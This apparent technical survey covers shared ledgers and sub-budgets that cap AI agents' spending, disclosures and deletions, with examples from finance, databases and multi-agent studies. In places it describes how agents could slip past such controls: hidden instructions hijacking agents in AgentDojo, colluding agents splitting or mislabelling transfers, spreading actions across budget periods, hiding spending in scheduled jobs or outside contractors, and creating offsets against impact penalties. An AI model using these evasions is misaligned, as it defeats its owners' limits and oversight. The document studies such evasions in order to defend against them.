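Suppose an agent may spend $10,000, delete 500 records and disclose 20. It tries to pay a contractor $800 and send the contractor 30 customer records. The payment is within its limit, but the disclosure isn't, and unspent money can't make up the difference, so the ledger refuses the whole action. The ledger has to check and reserve all the units in one indivisible step.

Chen's software partly does this. Reading data does not count against the main budget, but a separate read budget tracks it for privacy review. Chen leaves for future work the question of how much a loss of privacy should count. European trading firms already have to limit their orders by value, volume and number of messages, so separate limits can work at high speed.

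Separate caps still require value judgments, because someone has to decide that 20 disclosures are acceptable and 21 are not. They also allow the agent to reach every cap at once. An owner who could tolerate a $10,000 loss or a 20-record leak, but not both, needs a limit on the combination as well.

A simple count of records can misstate the harm of disclosing them. Sending the same record to the same person twice may do little extra harm, while a name and a diagnosis that are harmless separately can be damaging together. The ledger could count distinct records per recipient and treat certain combinations as a single, much larger disclosure. The grounds for releasing a reservation also differ between budgets. A verified backup can justify releasing the reservation for a pending deletion, but deleting an email doesn't restore the disclosure budget once the recipient has read the record.

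## Commitments that resolve together, offset or exclude one another

The $11,000 reserve for 100 open orders depended on each order filling or failing independently, but their outcomes often share a cause. If an agent has offered $1,000 for each of 100 lots of steel and the market price drops, every seller has the same reason to accept on the same day.

### One event behind a hundred orders

Keep the 5% chance for each order, and add a 2% chance of an event that fills all of them. The expected total rises only a little:

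0.98 × $5,000 + 0.02 × $100,000 = $6,900

The 99th percentile rises from $11,000 to $100,000. Any smaller reserve would fall short whenever the event happened, which is 2% of the time, but a reserve set at the 99th percentile can fall short at most 1% of the time.

Each order now fills 6.9% of the time. A ledger that used this exact rate but treated the orders as independent would reserve $13,000. The other $87,000 comes from the orders filling together, which can't be learned from data on single orders, however accurate.

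Past records may not contain the event either. If it has a 2% chance of happening each month, there is a 48% chance that three years of records include no example.

Even with the right probabilities, a percentile can miss a disaster that is slightly rarer than its cutoff. If the event's chance were 0.5%, the 99th percentile would still be $11,000, even though the event would still cost $100,000. Expected shortfall, the average total in the worst 1% of cases, would be about $56,000. Mohammadi prices actions by percentile because operators know the measure, but notes that percentiles can be unreliable when risks are combined, a problem expected shortfall doesn't have.

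### When separate weights add up correctly

Fixed weights are convenient because a new order can be weighted without examining the others, and bank regulators like them for the same reason. Gordy (2002) proved in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* that such weights give the right total only if a single shared cause drives all the correlation between exposures and no exposure makes up more than a tiny share of the total.

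Gordy describes a borrower with a 2% chance of defaulting in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. These states have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the average default rate is 1.1%. In a very large pool of small loans to such borrowers, individual luck averages out, and about 2% of the pool defaults in a recession. A bank that wants enough capital for 99% of cases should therefore weight each loan by the 2% rate, because capital based on the average rate would be too little whenever there is a recession, which is 25% of the time.

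The same method works for the agent's 100 orders. Every order fills during the event, so each is weighted at 100%, and the weighted orders add up to the correct total of $100,000.

It stops working when there are several causes. Suppose 50 of the orders depend on the steel price and the other 50 on a supplier restocking its warehouse, and the two events are independent:

| Chance of each event | Sum of the two groups' separate 99th percentiles | 99th percentile of all 100 orders |
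|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 | $53,000 |
| 0.7% | $16,000 | $52,000 |

With 2% events, adding the groups overstates the total because both events rarely happen in the same period. With 0.7% events, adding them understates the total, because each group's percentile misses its own event but there is a 1.4% chance that at least one happens. The right weight for a steel order therefore depends on what else is in the ledger. Gordy found a simple and accurate correction for pools with some large exposures, but no similarly simple one for multiple causes. He considered the single-cause assumption empirically untenable.

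An owner who can't model all this can still add up face values, which never understates the total. A less strict option is to group orders by cause, count each group at the most it could cost, and add the groups with no reduction for diversification. Banks similarly handle derivatives under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach to counterparty credit risk* by calculating a separate amount for each of five asset classes, such as currencies and commodities, and adding the amounts without such a reduction.

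The owner can know the cause without knowing how strong its effect will be. *How Credit Line Drawdowns and Repayments Affected Bank Performance During COVID-19* (Acharya, Engle and colleagues, 2024) examines the rush to draw on credit lines in March 2020. Companies' drawdowns, mostly unrelated until then, suddenly became highly correlated. Banks with more undrawn commitments lost more of their share value that month, although the same commitments had made little difference before.

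Acharya and colleagues also compared drawdowns with stock market returns in two crises. If the market fell 40%, companies would be expected to draw about 26% of their credit based on the pattern from 2007 to 2009, and 40% based on the pattern from the pandemic. A bank that had correctly identified market falls as the cause of drawdowns, but estimated their effect from the earlier crisis, would have reserved about a third too little for the pandemic. The pandemic pattern comes from only two quarters, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

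### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi's simulation of fifty purchasing agents is the most direct test of shared causes in a group of AI agents. The simulation runs for 1,000 time steps. Each agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step, but a price alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the agents make about 125 proposals during those 50 steps and 24 during the other 950.

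A typical purchase is worth about $15,000. The company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, so the other 25% is a lasting loss. It can tolerate $250,000 of such losses.

When the only checks were a $50,000 cap per purchase and a rate limit per agent, all 300 runs exceeded the tolerance. Mohammadi then changed the size of the fleet and kept the tolerance fixed:

| Agents | Average loss with per-action checks | Average loss with a shared ledger |
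|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The figure of 48 mostly reflects the number of agents. Twenty times as many agents make twenty times as many purchases, and a real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate more than $250,000. The finding that per-action checks don't limit the total is more robust.

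The shared ledger reserves 52% of each purchase's value, which is the 95th percentile of its loss. The 0.48 is the average loss, 25% of value, divided by the 52% reserved. There were no overruns in 300 runs, so the true overrun rate under these conditions is probably below 1.3%.

#### The cost in blocked work

Once the burst had used up the budget, later orders had to wait. Changing the budget's size did not solve the problem. A budget of half the tolerance still let through 93% of routine purchases, while a budget of twice the tolerance led to overruns in 33% of runs. Letting an outside authority approve up to 50 extra purchases per period restored 93% of the work after the burst. This added $75,000 of exposure, but someone had explicitly accepted it.

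Weighting purchases by type also helped. In a mix of refundable and final purchases, the ledger let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value did, but only 1.2 times as much when the types were more alike.

The alternatives were weaker. The circuit breaker reacted only after losses had occurred. Per-action checks failed when colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance.

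The shared ledger let through $459,000 of that transfer, however finely the agents divided it. Counted at 52% of its value, that amount uses about $239,000 of a $250,000 budget, so the attackers could still have blocked almost everyone else. Capping each agent's share reduced the amount let through to $200,000. In a separate test, giving a misbehaving workflow its own smaller budget let 89% of a neighboring workflow's work through, up from 48%.

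#### Where the shared ledger fails

Mohammadi also tested the ledger with charges that were wrong in several ways:

| What goes wrong | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents label final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The price alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same fall in recovery, with higher charges starting five steps late | 39% |

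Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side when setting charges, because charges that are too high are easier for an operator to notice than charges that are too low. At four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed value got through.

The fall in recovery causes the same problem as the 100 orders. Purchases made during the burst lose 75% of their value on average, but the ledger has reserved only 52%. On these averages, a run exceeds its budget if the burst takes more than about 54% of it.

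Raising the charges once the burst begins helps only if the software reacts almost immediately. At each step of the burst, the agents propose about 2.5 purchases, which use roughly $20,000 of budget. Half the budget would be gone in six or seven steps, so a ten-step delay was no better than having no detector.

#### Whether real agents act together

Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether agents outside the simulation behave the same way. τ-bench tests customer service agents, and AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in an agent's data can hijack it. About 22% of the agents' tool calls changed something outside the agent, for example by paying, deleting or sending.

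In τ-bench, the task largely determined which of these actions an agent took. This is weak evidence, because agents asked to handle the same refund should take the same action. AgentDojo is more informative because its agents encountered the same hidden instruction while working on different tasks. For the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of agents took the same outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

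Mohammadi concludes that correlated actions are the common case. The benchmarks show that agents respond alike to the same trigger, but not how often agents in one company encounter the same trigger at the same time. A shared ledger can handle many agents buying together because it counts every purchase. In the simulation, the ledger failed when the purchases also lost more value together, but the traces don't measure losses.

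#### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation has no refunds and doesn't run the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling. Each purchase produces its loss when it executes, so nothing stays pending for weeks, no outcome is unknown, and no reservation returns to the budget too soon. The absence of overruns therefore doesn't show how a ledger would handle late invoices or lost replies.

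Refunds would free some budget, so the study probably overstates how much work a ledger blocks. They would also let a faulty supplier or a dishonest agent free budget that the company still needs. The safety results are also optimistic because Mohammadi calculated the charges from the same probabilities that generated the losses, while a real owner would have to estimate them.

### Netting opposite orders

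A refund is one kind of offset, and an opposite trade is another. Suppose an agent holds 100 tons of copper, with open orders to buy 50 and sell 80. Netting lets the opposite commitments cancel in the count:

100 + 50 − 80 = 70 tons

The agent ends up with 70 tons only if every order fills. It holds 150 if only the buys fill and 20 if only the sells fill. In the terms of O'Neil's escrow method, 70 is val, 20 is inf and 150 is sup. With a cap of 120 tons, the net figure of 70 is under the limit, but the agent could end up 30 tons over it.

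One-sided outcomes are also quite likely. Traders usually place buy orders below the market price and sell orders above it, so a falling price fills the buys and leaves the sells open. The agent therefore ends up holding more copper as copper loses value.

Trading systems often check each side separately. The trading software firm Trading Technologies, in Trading Technologies' *Account position examples*, adds the current position, the open orders on one side and the new order, and compares this worst case with the limit. CME Group's *Calculating ICC Limits*, from the US futures exchange operator, uses these formulas:

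long usage = open buys + completed buys − completed sells

short usage = open sells + completed sells − completed buys

An open sell doesn't appear in the first formula, so it can't make room for more buying. If the copper agent bought its 100 tons that day, its long usage is 150. Its short usage is −20, because it would still hold 20 tons if every sell filled.

In one of CME Group's examples, a trader with a limit of 100 contracts buys 20 and can then buy another 80. If the trader places an order to sell 20, the number they can buy stays at 80 until the sale goes through, then returns to 100.

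CME's system resets completed trades to zero every afternoon, so it limits each day's trading, not the total position. If an impact budget reset the same way, an agent could get around the limit by spreading its actions over several periods. When Mohammadi's simulated agents spread a campaign over three budget periods, resetting the ledger each time let 72% of it through.

Some limits do net open orders. *Risk Limit Types*, from Cboe, another US exchange operator, describes a gross limit, which adds all open and completed buys and sells, and a net limit, which subtracts the sells from the buys. At $1 a ton, the copper agent counts for $230 against the gross limit and $70 against the net limit.

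The net figure doesn't change when an order fills, because Cboe counts open and completed orders alike. If all the buys fill, the agent holds 150 tons and the net figure is still $70. If the agent then cancels its sells, the figure rises to $150, too late for the limit to block the purchases. A firm can use both limits together, though neither includes market orders until they execute, because they have no price when they are entered.

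#### When a pending offset deserves credit

CME makes one exception for pending offsets. A calendar spread is a single order to buy a contract for one month and sell the same product for another. An order for 100 spreads counts as 15 contracts on each side instead of 100. The lower count is presumably reasonable because the exchange trades both halves together, so the trader doesn't end up with just one. If the halves are different products, each counts in full.

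For an agent's ledger, the equivalent would be a system that guarantees that either both actions happen or neither does. A swap with one supplier might qualify if the supplier's software processes the return and the replacement as one transaction, but a promise to return the old part later would not.

Banks may also net contracts with the same trading partner. Suppose one contract is worth $10 million to the bank and another is worth $8 million to the partner. If the partner goes bankrupt and no netting agreement applies, its liquidator could demand the $8 million while the bank waits with other creditors for its $10 million. An enforceable agreement would combine the two contracts into a single claim of $2 million, owed to the bank.

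The Basel Committee sets strict conditions for counting the smaller figure:

- A contract must create a single legal obligation, so that only the net sum is due if the partner defaults or goes bankrupt.
- Written legal reviews must conclude that courts would uphold this under the law of the partner's country, the law governing the trades and the law governing the netting agreement.
- The bank must keep checking whether changes in the law affect the agreement.
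- National supervisors must be satisfied that the agreement is enforceable. If any relevant supervisor isn't, neither side gets the benefit.

The agreement also can't let the surviving party withhold what it owes a bankrupt partner. A contract that fails these tests counts separately. Even when netting is valid, the bank adds an amount for future price changes. Extra collateral can reduce that amount, but never below 5% of its full size.

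Most of an agent's offsetting commitments would not count as a single obligation, because they involve different parties. An agent that orders 50 pumps from a supplier and arranges to sell them to a customer must still pay the supplier if the customer backs out. The full cost of the pumps should therefore stay in the ledger until the customer's payment is final.

Netting makes even less sense for harms that don't cancel. An agent that deletes 100 customer records and creates 100 new ones leaves the database the same size, but the old data are gone. A penalty on net impact could also encourage an agent to create its own offsets, a problem researchers on low-impact AI have studied.

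### Alternatives of which only one should happen

Offsets can leave a ledger counting too little, but alternatives can make it count too much. Suppose an agent has holds on three hotel rooms costing $900, $800 and $700, and its owner needs only one. The right reservation depends on what prevents the agent from paying for more than one:

| What limits the agent to one room | Reservation |
|---|---|
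| The system can confirm only one hold | The largest cost, $900 |
| The agent intends to cancel the other two | The sum, $2,400 |

The amount to count depends on the hotels' terms. If each hold lapses unless somebody confirms it, the runtime can block more than one confirmation, so counting $900 is enough. If each hold becomes a paid booking unless somebody cancels it, the agent could owe $2,400 if it does nothing. The count should also include cancellation fees. With a $50 fee for each canceled room, the owner could pay $1,000 even if everything went as planned.

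Trying alternatives one at a time also prevents more than one from going through. *A Multidatabase Transaction Model for InterBase* (Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues, 1990) presents a design for database transactions with built-in alternatives, for use across systems that belong to different companies. In its example, a travel agent tries the Sheraton first, the Hilton only if the Sheraton fails, and the Ramada only if both fail. Because at most one request is active at a time, a ledger needs to reserve only the price of the most expensive room.

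This works only if "failed" means that the hotel can no longer charge, and a timeout doesn't prove that. Elmagarmid and colleagues also count a step as failed if it finishes without achieving its purpose. A room booked for the wrong night fits that definition and could still cost $900, so its cost has to be settled in the ledger before the agent tries the next hotel.

Stock and options traders face the same choice with one-cancels-another orders, which are grouped so that filling one should cancel the rest. Interactive Brokers' *Using the One-Cancels-Another (OCA) Order Attribute in IBKR’s IBUSOPT* describes an "overfill protection" setting that sends only one order at a time to an exchange. Without it, several orders may be at exchanges at the same time, and more than one can fill. The broker doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will arrive before an order executes.

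Whether a ledger should reserve for every order in a linked group can depend on one setting. Interactive Brokers' *OCA Types*, written for people whose programs place orders, lists three ways to handle the remaining orders after a fill. Two of them protect against excess fills by holding the other orders back. The third reduces the other orders in proportion but doesn't hold them back, so a ledger should reserve for all of them.

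The protection is weaker still when the trader's own computer does the cancelling, as it does on the trading platform NinjaTrader when a broker doesn't support linked orders. NinjaTrader's help page gives the example of a trader with one order to sell at a profit and another to sell if the price falls. The profit order fills, then the market turns and the other order fills before the cancellation gets through. The computer also can't cancel the remaining order if it crashes or loses its connection.

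An agent that plans to cancel its spare hotel rooms is in the same position. The amount reserved in its ledger can fall as each hotel confirms a cancellation, from $2,400 to $1,600 and then to $900 if the agent keeps the most expensive room. Holding all three rooms may still be worthwhile if they are likely to sell out, but the agent needs another $1,500 of free budget until the cancellations are final.

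The two cancellations share a cause of failure. If the agent crashes before it sends them, the owner pays for all three rooms. Discounting the $1,500 because cancellations usually work would hide this risk. If each one succeeds 98% of the time, the expected cost of the three holds is only $930.

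## Delegated subtasks and divided budgets

An agent has a record of the commitments it makes itself, such as three hotel rooms it is holding. But a helper it delegates work to can place its own orders and start further helpers, and the owner's cap still has to cover everything they all do. The agent can give the helper a sub-budget deducted from its own free budget, or all the agents can reserve from one shared ledger each time they act.

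### A sub-budget on the running example

The purchasing agent has a cap of $10,000, with $6,000 settled, $3,000 in open orders and $1,000 free. It starts a workshop agent to equip a small workshop and gives it $800. The workshop agent buys a vise, then starts a shelving agent with $300 of that money.

| Event | Purchasing agent's free budget | Workshop agent's free budget | Shelving agent's free budget | Spent on the workshop |
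|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | – | – | $0 |
| The workshop agent receives $800 | $200 | $800 | – | $0 |
| It buys a vise for $350 | $200 | $450 | – | $350 |
| It gives the shelving agent $300 | $200 | $150 | $300 | $350 |
| The shelving agent buys shelves for $220 | $200 | $150 | $80 | $570 |
| The shelving agent returns $80 | $200 | $230 | $0 | $570 |
| The workshop agent returns $230 | $430 | $0 | $0 | $570 |

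Every row adds up to $1,000, so the total can't pass $10,000 however the helpers divide the money. The purchasing agent's ledger doesn't need an entry for the shelving agent.

The last two steps are safe only if no supplier can still add to its bill. If the shelving agent shuts down while a supplier still can, its open reservations should pass to the workshop agent.

### The same subtask on a shared ledger

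With a shared ledger, the helpers hold no money. The workshop agent's vise passes the check because $6,000 + $3,000 + $350 is under $10,000. The purchasing agent can still set a limit of $800 for the workshop agent, which can set one of $300 for the shelving agent. Zhang's Agent libOS runtime handles quantities such as tool calls and file writes in this way, applying each charge to the process that acts and to all of its ancestors. After the shelves arrive, the accounts look like this:

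| Account | Charged | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving agent | $220 | $300 |
| Workshop agent | $570 | $800 |
| Purchasing agent | $9,570 | $10,000 |

An order has to fit under every limit above it. The $220 appears in all three rows, but only the bottom row measures the owner's exposure.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to place a $400 order just after it starts the workshop agent. If the workshop agent has a sub-budget, the purchasing agent has only $200 free and can't place the order, even though the workshop will end up costing only $570. With a shared ledger, whichever agent acts first can use the money, so the order goes through and $30 is left after the workshop is paid for. But a $700 order would also have gone through, leaving the workshop agent too little to buy even the vise. A sub-budget would have prevented this by reserving the workshop agent's money.

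### Counting the same money twice, or not at all

Mixing the two designs can count a purchase twice. If the ledger removes $800 for the workshop agent and then also charges the $350 vise to the purchasing agent, it shows $9,000 + $800 + $350 = $10,150. The true exposure is $9,800, because the vise comes out of the $800. The ledger would needlessly block every new order. Adding up the helpers' reports can cause the same error. The workshop agent reports $570 and the shelving agent $220, but the $570 already includes the $220.

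The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the workshop agent that it may spend $800 but keeps its own free budget at $1,000 because none of it has been spent yet. If each agent checks only its own balance, they can spend $1,800 and take the total to $10,800. The possible overspend grows with each level of delegation. If the workshop agent also let two helpers spend $800 each, and each helper did the same with two more, the workshop agent and its six helpers could spend $5,600 in total.

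Requiring each helper's limit to be lower than its parent's doesn't stop helpers from overspending together. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a session starts with ceilings on compute cost, irreversible effects and the depth of delegation, among other things, and these can only fall as agents pass work along. But an agent with $1,000 could give two helpers ceilings of $800 each, and together they could spend $1,600. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that copying a permission to two helpers gives neither a wider permission, yet both may spend the last dollar. Software therefore has to track what the whole chain has used, as *Bounded Agents* also proposes.

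### Conservation laws and their gaps

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, begin with a team of four research agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and produced a $47,000 bill for model calls. Their remedy is a contract for each agent that limits its resources and time. When an agent with budget B delegates work, the budgets bᵢ of its helpers must satisfy

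b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. They suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for unexpected costs and adding to that reserve whatever finished helpers didn't use. A coordinator with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give three helpers 30,000 each. If one of them finishes after using 18,000, the coordinator has 22,000 to hand out.

In a test of the law, a team of three agents researched, analyzed and reported on 50 topics, and their allocations never added up to more than the total. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the software checks the sum when it creates the contracts, so a violation would have meant a programming error. In one trial, an agent allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. This didn't violate the law, which limits only how much agents are allocated.

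Ye and Tan's software checks token use only between calls, so it can't stop a call that is already running. Some of the controls that overspent in Khan's tests also checked only between calls.

In another of their experiments, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With contracts, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 it used without them. It solved 52.9% of the problems with contracts and 60.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents under contract also had half as many rounds of revision and received updates on their remaining budget, so the token cap may account for little of the saving.

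#### A negative allowance in Concordat

*Concordat*, the library that leaves dollar accounting to the application, splits budgets by removing the child's allowance from the parent. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If a parent with $1,000 gave a child −$500, the subtraction left the parent with

$1,000 − (−$500) = $1,500

The two balances still added up to $1,000, so a check on the sum would have passed. But the parent could spend $1,500, and nobody would collect the child's debt. A conservation law therefore also needs a rule that no balance can be negative, which version 0.0.4 added.

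Concordat also forbids a child from having an unlimited budget for anything its parent has a limited budget for. Its published experiments tested whether agents ask customers for confirmation, so they don't show how well budget splitting works in practice.

#### Lost replies and merged branches

Taking back a helper's allowance after a timeout can cause an overrun in the same way as releasing a reservation too early. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator with a budget for two payments gives helpers A and B one each. B pays, but the reply to A's payment goes missing, so the coordinator passes A's allowance to B, which pays again. A's payment then goes through, making three, although the coordinator never had more than two allocated at once.

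Budgets can also grow when branches come back together. Suppose two helpers both have a record of the same unspent $300, and both pass it to a third agent that combines their work. If that agent adds up what it received, it has $600. Zhu and Wang prevent this by tracking where each unit of budget came from and merging only amounts that don't overlap. At every moment, their ledger must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total issued

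A's unanswered payment would stay under "uncertain" until the payment service proved what had happened, or the owner wrote the money off.

Zhu and Wang tested the design by using software to explore possible sequences of events in a small model of the system, and by crashing two database processes partway through their work. The tests caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded payments after a timeout. They didn't involve live language models or a real deployment.

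### One limit divided among five exchanges

The simplest way to avoid this bookkeeping is to divide the budget once and never move any of it. When the SEC adopted the market access rule, it said that brokers could set a customer's credit limit separately for each market, provided the separate limits add up to a reasonable overall limit. Its example is a customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five exchanges, each with a limit of $200,000.

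Each exchange has to check orders as if the customer had used the full $200,000 at every other exchange. A customer who has placed $200,000 of orders at one exchange and none at the other four therefore can't order any more at the first, although $800,000 is unused. If the broker raised that exchange's limit to $400,000 because the others had no orders, the customer could later use the full limit at all five and reach $1,200,000.

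Fixed shares are safe and need no communication, but they leave more money idle as the number of agents grows. In Mohammadi's simulation, fifty purchasing agents shared a budget of $250,000, and a typical purchase needed a reservation of about $7,800. Equal shares would have been $5,000 each, so no agent could have made a typical purchase.

### Moving allowances without constant coordination

Database researchers found ways for sites to keep separate limits while transferring unused allowance to one another. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives the example of two air bases that have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 in total. If each base sets itself a minimum of 50, it can send away 30 aircraft without contacting the other.

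A base that needs to send away 40 must lower its minimum to 40, but doing that first would allow the total to fall to 90. It therefore sends a request for the other base to raise its minimum to 60, which the other base may refuse, and waits for confirmation before lowering its own.

The same order of steps works for spending limits. Suppose agents X and Y have limits that add up to the budget B, and X wants to give Y $100:

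1. X checks that its settled spending and open reservations would fit within the lower limit, then lowers its limit by $100.
2. X sends Y a message about the transfer.
3. Y raises its limit by $100.

Between the first and last steps, the limits add up to B − $100. If Y raised its limit first, the total would briefly be B + $100. If the message gets lost, nobody can use the $100, but the cap still holds. Messages can arrive out of order without breaking the cap, because each one carries a change to the limit and not a new total. But a message that Y applied twice would break it, so the agents need a way to recognize duplicates.

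The protocol also lets an owner cut a budget while agents are using it. In another example, a company's headquarters holds a project budget of 20 units, and headquarters and the project site agree on a dividing line at 10. Without asking the other, the project can spend up to 10 and headquarters can cut the budget to as low as 10. To cut it further, headquarters has to wait until the project has lowered its own limit.

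Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina calculated that their protocol would process 83% more transactions than one that coordinates every transaction between the two sites, or 25% more if transactions are slower to run. They based these figures on assumptions about how much work each step takes, and the figures apply when neither site reaches its limit.

#### Bounded counters

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) developed a related method, called a bounded counter, in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*. It treats the distance between a number and its limit as a supply of rights. If a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights, each allowing a site to subtract one. A site can use the rights it holds without contacting the others, or transfer some to another site.

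Here is their example after some activity at three sites:

| Site | Rights created | Received | Given away | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Site 1 created a right by adding one to the counter. The counter now stands at 30, and the sites hold 20 rights between them, exactly enough to bring it down to 10.

The sites don't need up-to-date information about one another. Only the site itself can record the rights it uses or gives away, so its record of those is always complete. Its record of the rights it has received may be out of date, but that can only make it underestimate how much it may spend.

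The counter also handles duplicate messages. Sites exchange running totals, such as "10 rights transferred so far from site 0 to site 1", and keep the larger figure when two records differ, so receiving the same total twice changes nothing.

In the background, a site that runs low on rights asks a better-supplied one for half the difference between their holdings. Balegas and colleagues tested this with data centers in the eastern US, the western US and Europe. When clients counted down from 6,000, an ordinary counter that checked the value before subtracting exceeded the limit, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The bounded counter never exceeded the limit, and most of its operations were fast, with occasional delays when a site ran out of rights and had to request more.

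### When a site is cut off

Suppose the workshop agent loses its connection after buying the vise. With a sub-budget, it can still spend its remaining $450, and the purchasing agent can still spend its own $200. Neither can use the other's money. With a shared ledger, the workshop agent can't spend anything, while the purchasing agent can spend all the uncommitted money.

No design can let both of them spend the same $450 during the outage, because neither can find out whether the other has already done so. Zhu and Wang prove more generally that money must already belong to one side if it is to remain available during a break in communication. An agent that has used up its share may have to wait indefinitely if the connection never returns.

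Balegas and colleagues note that if a data center fails permanently, the others can recover its rights because the counter records who held them. Recovering an agent's budget this way is riskier. If the workshop agent ordered $300 of tools just before its computer failed, the surviving records might still show $450 unspent, even though the suppliers would deliver the tools. The money can safely return to the purchasing agent's ledger only if there is evidence of what the workshop agent ordered and a way to block any orders it sends later.

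### Knight Capital's lost count

Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012 shows how quickly delegated orders can multiply when a system stops checking them against the count that limits them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the brokerage's order router, SMARS, which received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into "child" orders that it sent to the market. The number of shares in the parent order was, in effect, a budget for its child orders.

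An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares its child orders had bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that once activated Power Peg. A technician didn't install the code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received the count. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but didn't send this information to the router.

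The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The trades covered more than 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million per customer order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The SEC found several gaps in Knight's exposure limits:

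- Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders that were still outstanding.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, which wasn't connected to any firm-wide control that could block orders.
- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

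Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That is the check a sub-budget provides:

shares traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order

Even the original Power Peg count was incomplete by this standard, because it covered only completed trades. Power Peg could still have sent too many child orders while earlier ones were waiting to trade, though the excess would probably have been much smaller.

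Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. An agent's runtime should therefore be able to stop new orders before anyone has found the cause. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Delegation the ledger cannot see

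Knight at least had records of its child orders somewhere in its systems. But an agent can delegate in ways that leave no useful entry in the ledger. Proposals to penalize an AI system's impact face the same difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 500 emails and pays an outside marketing agent $50 to promote a product. The marketing agent sends 100,000 emails. The ledger records $50 and perhaps one message, because it counts only the agent's own actions. The contract should set a maximum number of emails, and the ledger should reserve that number when the agent signs.

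If the outside agent works for a fixed fee and pays its own costs, the fee is the owner's full financial exposure. If the owner has agreed to reimburse those costs, the ledger must also reserve the largest reimbursement the contract allows.

A scheduled job can hide spending under another identity. Suppose an agent can edit its company's job scheduler and creates a job that buys $100 of supplies every night from the purchasing department's account. A ledger that tracks only the agent's account records only a change to a settings file. The job spends $3,000 in 30 nights and keeps running after the agent has shut down. The ledger should count the job as a standing order from the moment the agent creates it. To enforce this, the scheduler could reject any job that doesn't come with a sub-budget from the ledger.

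Creating a new budget can be as easy as borrowing another account. Khan's Rust library prevents the race among child agents by stopping helpers from copying a budget. But any code with access to the function that creates budgets can make a new one, so agents must not have access to that function.

Like the Airlock, all these safeguards fail if an agent has its own credentials. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a payment protocol for agents, recommends keeping the keys and the spending rules in a separate process. That process reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself, so an agent can't get a $5,000 payment approved by describing it as $50. If the process can't read a payment, it sends the request to a person.

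This works for payments because somebody has to sign them, but many other effects need no special credential. An agent that can send email can ask a colleague to delete a database. The ledger will record only the email, so the agent's budget won't catch the request, though the company's controls on that colleague may. Comparing the ledger with bank statements, server logs and other teams' accounts can reveal such actions afterwards, but by then it may be too late to undo them.

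## How low-impact AI proposals count effects that have not happened yet

A ledger counts only the kinds of effect that somebody has listed, so it would miss the emailed request to delete a database. Researchers on low-impact AI have tried to avoid needing a list by penalizing any large change to the world, including harms nobody thought of in advance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the difficulty with two tasks. An agent crossing a room should go around a vase in its path, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Neither breakage is reversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would save the vase and rule out the omelette. They subtract a penalty from the task reward instead:

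score = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The penalty depends on d, which measures how far the actual state deviates from a baseline state, and β, which sets how heavily that deviation counts. Even a modest penalty for breaking a vase is enough to make the agent go around it, since the detour takes only a little longer. The agent will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking them.

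Since the agent maximizes this score, a large reward can justify a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose formula U = u − μR has the same form, therefore put an upper bound on the task reward. That turns the penalty into a rough cap. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing earns no reward and no penalty. The agent will act only if

task reward − β × d ≥ 0

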